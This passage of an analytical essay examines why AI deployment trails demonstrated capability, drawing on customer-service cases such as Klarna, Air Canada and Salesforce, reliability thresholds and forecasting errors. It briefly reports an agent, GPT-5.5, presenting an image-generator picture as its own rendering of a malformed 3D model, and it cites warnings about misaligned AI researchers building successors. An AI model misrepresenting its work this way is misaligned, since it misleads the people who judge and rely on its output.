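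Workflow matters more, since a tool that produces too many false alarms can take more time than it saves. Even a tool that saves time may not reduce the number of jobs. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that screening programs are already short of radiologists and that new guidelines recommend mammograms for more age groups. Germany's program also requires two radiologists to read each mammogram, so AI could take over a lot of the reading there before radiologists ran out of work.

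Reliability and liability are hard to separate as causes, because a mistake that does more harm also brings a bigger lawsuit. Either could explain why AI has been allowed to act alone mainly on narrow or low-risk tasks. Utah provides a better test, because the state agreed not to enforce the licensing rules that normally prevent software from prescribing. Seven months later, a doctor was still approving each of the chatbot's prescription renewals, because the state was waiting for evidence that it could work safely without one. A lack of proven reliability was therefore still holding back unsupervised use after the main state legal barrier had been removed.

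Federal law could still stop the pilots from spreading. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, told Perrone that it had not authorised any AI chatbots, and a state cannot waive federal rules. Utah is expanding its pilots quickly anyway, and officials have asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

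## Customer service and the cost of wrong answers

A prescription chatbot needs a doctor's oversight because a bad renewal can kill someone, but most call-centre questions carry no such risk. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish pay-later company Klarna, gave "Hey, did I pay Klarna?" as a typical example, according to the trade publication CX Dive. An assistant that can see the account can answer in seconds. Thousands of customers ask the same question, and those who get a wrong answer will often notice and ask again.

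Other contacts are much harder. CX Today, another trade publication, recommends sending disputed charges, complaints, exceptions to policy and distressed customers to a person. An angry customer may reject even a correct answer. Someone who wants a late fee waived may already know the policy and want a person with the authority to make an exception. Such requests often have no single correct result, unlike the tasks in tests such as τ-bench.

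Handling refunds is harder for an assistant than answering questions because it has to act and can pay out the wrong amount. In Li and colleagues' customer service test, even Claude Opus 5 failed more than half of the tasks at least once.

### The Air Canada ruling

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount. The airline refused, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

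Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of a Canadian small-claims tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Business Law Today points out that the ruling is not a court decision, and Sookman (2024) calls it an incremental development of the law on automated tools. The ruling is also not evidence of how often language models make such mistakes, because Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was using.

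But the ruling affects the cost of an error. The damages covered what Moffatt had lost by relying on the answer, so a company's potential liability grows with the value of what its chatbot promises. If a check cost C$2 and every wrong answer cost C$812, the c/L rule would allow about one wrong answer in 400. However, few customers would spend 15 months pursuing that much. If only one in 20 did, the average error would cost the airline about C$41, and it could tolerate about one wrong answer in 20.

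Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to double-check one part of a website against another, so a company can't rely on customers to catch its mistakes. A repeated mistake could be expensive too. If 1,000 customers received the same misleading reply and lost the same amount, they would be owed about C$650,000.

### What an 80% resolution rate saves

Suppose a company gets 1,000 contacts a day, each taking an average of ten minutes of staff time, and staff cost $30 an hour. It then installs an assistant that resolves 80% of the contacts. Each row of the table adds one complication, using invented figures.

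| Situation | Staff minutes per day | Cost per day | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handle everything | 10,000 | $5,000 | None |
| The assistant resolves 800 contacts, and the other 200 take 10 minutes each | 2,000 | $1,000 | 80% |
| The other 200 are the hard ones and take 20 minutes each | 4,000 | $2,000 | 60% |
| Staff spend 5 more minutes on each, reading the chat and calming the customer | 5,000 | $2,500 | 50% |
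| Of the 800 "resolved" customers, 40 come back and take 25 minutes each | 6,000 | $3,000 | 40% |
| The assistant costs 50 cents per contact | 6,000 | $3,500 | 30% |

Much of the disappointment comes from the third row. The hard 20% of contacts already took up 40% of staff time, so an assistant that handles only the easy ones can't remove 80% of the work. A company that cut 80% of its staff because of the resolution rate would have only a third of the people it needed.

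The remaining $1,500 a day also has to cover the assistant's wrong answers. If each mistake cost $10, the company could afford 150 a day, or about one in five of the 760 contacts the assistant closes for good. If each cost $200, the earlier guess for a wrongly decided refund, eight mistakes a day would wipe out the saving, so the assistant would have to be right about 99% of the time.

### Job cuts at Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce

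In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its staff union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of a new AI voice bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports. That is about 44 calls a week for each of the 45 jobs. The bank's figure would justify the cuts only if a typical call took about 50 minutes.

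The union disputed even that figure. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union had an interest in the dispute, but after it took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal, the bank conceded that workloads had risen, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). In August the bank confirmed to Information Age that its decision had been wrong, and it let the workers stay. The bank had misjudged how much work was left for people. Nobody in these accounts blames wrong answers from the bot, and even a perfectly accurate bot would not have prevented the bank's mistake.

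Salesforce, which sells AI agents to other companies, went much further. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, told Fortune (2025) in July that AI agents had handled about a million customer conversations over six to nine months, that people had handled about as many, and that support costs had fallen by 17%. The percentage saved was therefore smaller than the share of conversations AI handled, as in the worked example.

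Benioff later said he had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people, according to NewsNation's *AI has enabled Salesforce to slash 4K support roles*. By then the AI and the support staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with customer satisfaction "about the same", as Briefly's *4,000 Salesforce customer service jobs cut due to AI* quotes him. Similar satisfaction scores don't show that the AI was as capable as the staff if it got the easier questions.

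The conversation counts do not explain a 44% staff cut either. A million conversations among 9,000 people is about 110 each over at least six months, or less than one per working day. Either support staff spent most of their time on something else, or the count covered only part of their work. Some of the 4,000 moved to other jobs, but ChannelNews' *Salesforce Cuts 4,000 Jobs As AI Agents Take Centre Stage* reports that the company had redeployed only "hundreds of employees". The cut is evidence that a large company thought it could manage with far fewer support staff, but weaker evidence that AI took over all the work the 4,000 had been doing.

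### Klarna's assistant from 2024 to 2026

Klarna announced in February 2024 that its new assistant, built with OpenAI, was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million, according to Fortune (2024). The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, CX Today reports. To match that, 700 people working 160 hours each would have to finish about 20 conversations an hour, or one every three minutes if they dealt with one customer at a time. Most of the questions were therefore probably simple.

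Fortune (2025) reports that Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested Klarna's bot and found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him on to a person, acting "as a filter to get to customer support". He called it underwhelming but praised it for not making things up. A company that limits its assistant in this way can keep errors rare and minor, but its staff still have to handle the difficult questions.

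In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers always to be able to speak to a person. The story, reprinted as The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), led to headlines saying that Klarna's AI had failed. But the new hiring programme had just two agents at the time, and Klarna's long-term aim was to use it to replace its few thousand outsourced workers. Siemiatkowski soon said that the headlines were wrong and that Klarna was giving AI more work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*.

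By November, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million, with customer satisfaction "on-par" with human agents. But Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive (2025) that customers had complained of generic answers, and that Klarna had "overpivoted" towards cutting costs and had laid off experienced service staff. Siemiatkowski denies that anyone lost a job, saying the contractors' employees moved to other clients.

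Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose 14%, from $51 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $58 million a year later, according to Klarna (2026). Revenue grew 27% over the same period, but the cost per active customer still rose by about 5%, from 46 to 48 cents. The assistant may nevertheless have made each answer cheaper, because the category includes operations other than customer service. The accounts don't show whether it saved $60 million, since nobody knows what Klarna's service would have cost without it.

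In early 2026, Klarna was using AI for easy questions and recruiting some of its own customers to answer others. Siemiatkowski described human help as a "VIP experience" and said satisfaction with these new agents was "through the roof", but gave no numbers. Klarna had not returned to its old way of working, but it no longer presented human support mainly as a cost to cut.

### Quick automation of the easy part

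Klarna began working with OpenAI in 2023 and had an AI assistant answering customers by early 2024. The easy part of customer service therefore reached unsupervised use much sooner than driverless taxis, which took 25 years. This supports the reliability-threshold explanation, which predicts a shorter wait for tasks where errors do little harm.

The slower progress on hard cases fits too, though less clearly. A spokesperson told CX Dive in May 2025 that the assistant handled two-thirds of inquiries, the same share that Klarna had announced 15 months earlier, though the spokesperson may have been repeating the old figure. During 2025, the assistant's workload grew by 22%, from the equivalent of 700 people to 853. But Klarna's active users grew by 32% in a year, so the larger workload did not mean that AI was taking over a larger share of the difficult cases.

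These figures come from companies with something to gain. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public while it promoted its assistant, and Salesforce's own support desk serves as an advertisement for its product. The figures also measure different things. Conversations counted as "handled by AI" may include customers who gave up, and satisfaction scores leave out anyone who did not answer the survey. A count of customers who did not need to contact the company again would be better evidence. Klarna says repeat issues fell by 25% after the launch, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many of the assistant's answers were wrong.

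Forecasts from company heads deserve similar caution. In May 2025, Siemiatkowski expected Klarna's workforce to fall from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year, and thought it "very likely" that the decline would speed up within 12 months. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) still gave the workforce as 3,000 and reported his new forecast of fewer than 2,000 by 2030, without layoffs. At Klarna's usual 20% annual turnover, the workforce would fall below 2,000 in two years if the company replaced nobody, so the 2030 forecast leaves room for a lot of hiring.

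Siemiatkowski does not expect AI to replace human customer service completely and disagrees with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on this point, according to CX Foundation (2026). Both have commercial interests in the question, since Altman sells the technology and Siemiatkowski is promoting a premium human service. Siemiatkowski compares human support to handmade furniture, which people came to value more once factories made cheap furniture, so his reason has little to do with errors. If he is right, some companies will keep people answering customers even after their assistants stop making mistakes, and a forecast based only on reliability would underestimate the number of jobs that remain.

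## How forecasters mistake demonstrated ability for readiness

A forecaster can be right about what an AI system can do and still predict its deployment years too early. Company heads have commercial reasons to give early dates, but people with nothing to sell make similar mistakes, often because they extrapolate the wrong number or ask too vague a question.

### Extrapolating the success rate

Suppose a system's success rate rises from 80% to 90% in a year, which halves its failure rate. If the failure rate keeps halving every year, the system will need more than six years to get from 90% to 99.9%. A straight line through the two success rates would instead reach 100% in one more year.

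The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as floor plans and animated advertisements. An agent succeeds if human judges find its work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. The table shows the success rate after a second increase of the same size, depending on what the forecaster extrapolates.

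| Number extrapolated | First step | Success rate after a second step |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, as a multiple | 6.3 times higher | 99.9% |
| Odds (successes per failure) | 7.3 times higher | 58% |
| Success rate, in percentage points | 13.3 points higher | 29% |
| Failure rate | 14% lower | 27% |

The top row is absurd because a third step would take the success rate past 600%, but headlines about a sixfold increase encourage that kind of extrapolation. Extrapolating the odds is usually better for a score that starts near zero, because the projected success rate then levels off as it approaches 100%. If the odds kept growing at this pace, the agents would reach 99% after about three more steps, and each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) would take slightly more than one step, but two measurements are far too few to show that this growth will continue.

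### Good-looking samples and missing supervisors

In one project, agents had to redesign a bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture of the new room, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model, which was malformed. Anyone who saw only the picture would have overestimated the agent.

An automated judge overestimated GPT-5.5, accepting 17.9% of its projects when human judges accepted 6.25%. The Center for AI Safety had calibrated the judge to match people on older models. Checking a project properly means opening the files in professional software, which AI agents still do badly. Karpathy is wary even of honest demonstrations. As strangecosmos quotes him, he considers a demonstration "cooked up just to show you" the worst kind and one that visitors can try for themselves a bit better, but neither is a product.

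Forecasters also go wrong when they don't say who will be monitoring the system. Brin didn't say in 2012, so nobody can settle whether his five-year forecast came true on time.

### Tasks and occupations

Surveys of AI researchers show how much a forecast can depend on whether the question is about tasks or jobs. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey in which 352 researchers estimated when "unaided machines" would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some of them estimated the same for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports two later rounds, the last with 2,778 researchers. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts gave each milestone a 50% chance.

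| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so the forecast dates for automating every task and automating all occupations should be almost the same. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ so much. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them of parts of the work that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind.

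In a preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some respondents may have estimated when AI would be adopted, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. If so, part of the gap reflects how long they expected deployment to take. The wording also mattered in other ways. Respondents asked how likely AI was to master every task by certain years implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while those asked when the chance would reach certain levels implied 17 years. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about the length of the delay, although they are strong evidence that wording affects forecasts.

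Breaking jobs into tasks can lead forecasters to predict less automation. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) describes how Frey and Osborne had experts rate 702 whole American occupations and concluded that 47% were at high risk of automation. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn examined the tasks within each job, their estimates for rich countries were only 9–14%. A job can look easy to automate because its best-known task is easy to automate. Hinton made this mistake about radiologists. If AI can do 19 of a job's 20 tasks alone, the employer may need fewer people but still needs someone for the remaining task.

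### Incentives and ordinary optimism

Missed dates also have simpler explanations. Companies that are raising money benefit from announcing early dates, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Either could lead someone to set too early a date for a demonstration as well as for a product. Musk missed the date for his coast-to-coast drive, which was only a demonstration, so confusing ability with readiness can't be the whole explanation.

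Forecasters without a product to promote have sometimes underestimated AI's abilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems.

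People have overestimated how soon AI would cut jobs. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), found that 32% of the previous year's respondents had expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. Only about half that share now reported that it had. Most respondents presumably weren't selling AI, so the need to raise money is a poor explanation for their error.

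The two surveys suggest that people underestimate the gap between what AI can do and what companies do with it. The evidence is thin, because the surveys covered different topics and had different respondents. Companies may also encourage this mistake, since one that wants investors to expect a product soon can show them its best demonstration.

### Agents in 2025 and 2026

On January 6, 2025, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies", according to NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called agents "the new digital workforce". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, said agents would do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

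A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of this had happened. Coding agents were impressive, but there was nothing comparable for other kinds of work. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

Altman's forecast is hard to score because he wrote "may" and did not say whether people would check the agents' work. He was right if supervised coding counts, since Google's engineers were already reviewing large amounts of AI-written code, but wrong if agents had to work on their own as employees do.

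Tinkoff and colleagues found that by August 2026, 40% of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. The share of all respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit was also unchanged, at 37%, so there was still little sign in companies' accounts of the promised change in output.

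Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, the two best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, none of the six models tested, including newer versions of both leaders, met Epoch's standard for an employee, according to Hong's follow-up article for Epoch on Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (2026). *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three benchmarks of office and freelance work and found their tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do a whole job.

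Companies also seem to have become more cautious about letting AI agents work unsupervised. In July 2026, 75% of surveyed organisations with autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year. By August the figure had fallen to 56%, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who answered the survey. Both figures also combine current practice with plans, so they don't show how many organisations already let agents make changes without review.

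### A decade of agents or a breakthrough in 2027

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that the industry had been making "overpredictions" and that this would be the decade of the agent, not the year. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting them. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did for electricity, because organisations change slowly and have good reason to be careful where mistakes are dangerous.

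The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much more sudden change. Its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance that the AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

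Their main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025, the company's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined benchmark score, up from 15, or about 1.9 times the old pace. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent extra speed. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times its old level. In the AI Futures Project's own model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

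The estimate is uncertain. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and at the low end AI would have added only 8% to the pace. METR concluded that growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but its public report leaves out the evidence. The forecasters have also predicted progress too early before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By the revised figure, the scenario was about a third too fast, which is still a far better record than most driverless-car companies had.

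These forecasts conflict less than they seem. By the group's definition, a superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. The company could pass that point and still employ people to check the AI's work. That would not contradict Karpathy, or Narayanan and Kapoor, who write about adoption across the whole economy. AI that could do all white-collar work before 2028 would contradict Karpathy's forecast of a decade, though companies might still take years to adopt it.

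### Whether AI research tolerates errors

AI companies might automate their own research quickly because most errors in it are cheap. As an invented example, suppose a failed small experiment wastes $100 and a person could check the plan for $20. By the c/L rule, which divides the cost of a check by the loss from an error, the company can skip the check if fewer than one plan in five is bad. If a mistake in a major training run wastes $10 million and a review costs $1,000, the company can skip the review only if fewer than one run in 10,000 has such a mistake. The acceptable error rate for the training run is therefore 2,000 times lower than for the small experiment, even though both happen in the same laboratory.

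The evidence supports the claim for experiments that a program can score. In ResearchGym, for example, the grading program could identify an agent's one successful run. METR's estimate also supports the claim, since unreliable agents could hardly speed up research that required as much reliability as driving does. AI researchers' expectations may have shifted the same way. Grace and colleagues found that forecasts for automating truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople had moved later since 2016, while the forecast for AI researchers had moved earlier.

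But Anthropic's staff still supervise much of this work, so a 1.7-times speed-up is weak evidence of what would happen without them. In August, the AI Futures Project admitted in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that it did not know what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. This avoids naming a reliability threshold, but it assumes that helping engineers leads smoothly to replacing them. Dolgov thinks the equivalent assumption is false for cars.

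Some mistakes in AI research would also be extremely harmful. Karpathy puts production software in the same category as driving because one error can expose millions of people's personal data, and he calls the possible damage "almost unbounded". Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably pursue the goals they intend. They expect terrible consequences if a misaligned one builds its own successors.

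The risk of serious harm delays deployment only if the company recognises it and expects to bear the consequences. A robotaxi crash is public, and a regulator can take the cars off the road the same week. By contrast, a subtle flaw in an AI model may go unnoticed for months, and much of the harm could fall on other people. The slow deployment of robotaxis is therefore a weak reason to expect AI companies to wait until their research agents are reliable, even where waiting would be wise.

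### Forecasting four stages separately

A forecaster can avoid most of these mistakes by giving separate dates for the first demonstration, supervised use, unsupervised use in a restricted domain, and general use. Each stage after the demonstration has its own threshold, and

waiting time = missing nines × time per nine.

The number of additional nines of reliability a system needs is log₁₀(current failure rate / threshold failure rate). If the costs that determine the threshold are hard to estimate, the forecaster can ask people who do the work how accurate the work has to be, as *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) did for tasks that computer vision might take over.

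Suppose an AI agent makes software changes that would each take an engineer an hour and cost $100. If a person reviews every change for $20, the agent saves money as long as it succeeds more than one time in five, ignoring its own fees. Without a reviewer, the earlier thresholds for software apply, so the agent can fail at most once in ten changes if bugs are easy to undo, and once in 500 if each bug costs $10,000.

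METR's 27-hour horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It implies that the agent currently fails at 2.5% of one-hour tasks if its risk of failure is constant, or about 9% if the risk falls during a task (k = 0.6). At the current rate of improvement, each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes 12 months in the first case and 20 in the second.

| Stage | Highest acceptable failure rate | Date if risk is constant | Date if risk falls |
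|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Any, if it succeeds once | Already passed | Already passed |
| Supervised use | 4 in 5 | Already passed | Already passed |
| Unsupervised, only for changes that are easy to undo | 1 in 10 | Already passed | Just passed |
| General use, with bugs that cost $10,000 | 1 in 500 | About December 2027 | About August 2029 |

The agent needs another 1.1 nines of reliability for general use in one case and 1.7 in the other, so the wait is 13 or 33 months. If AI research doubled the rate of improvement, either wait would halve. A forecaster who believes the AI Futures Project should therefore shorten the time per nine, but would still need a reliability threshold.

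The failure rate is less certain than the arithmetic. METR's tasks are tidier than most companies' code. If the agent failed four times as often on real work, general use would be delayed by between seven months and a little over a year, and the agent would no longer be reliable enough for the restricted stage. But not every failed task becomes an expensive bug, and automatic tests would catch some of the failures.

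The company also needs time to show that the agent has reached the threshold. If the threshold is one failure in 500 changes, then by the rule of three the company needs 1,500 changes without a serious bug, which takes 15 days at 100 changes a day. For a payment system in which a bug would cost $1 million, the threshold is one in 50,000. The agent would reach it between late 2029 and late 2032, but the company would then need about four years to show this, because it would need 150,000 changes without a serious bug.
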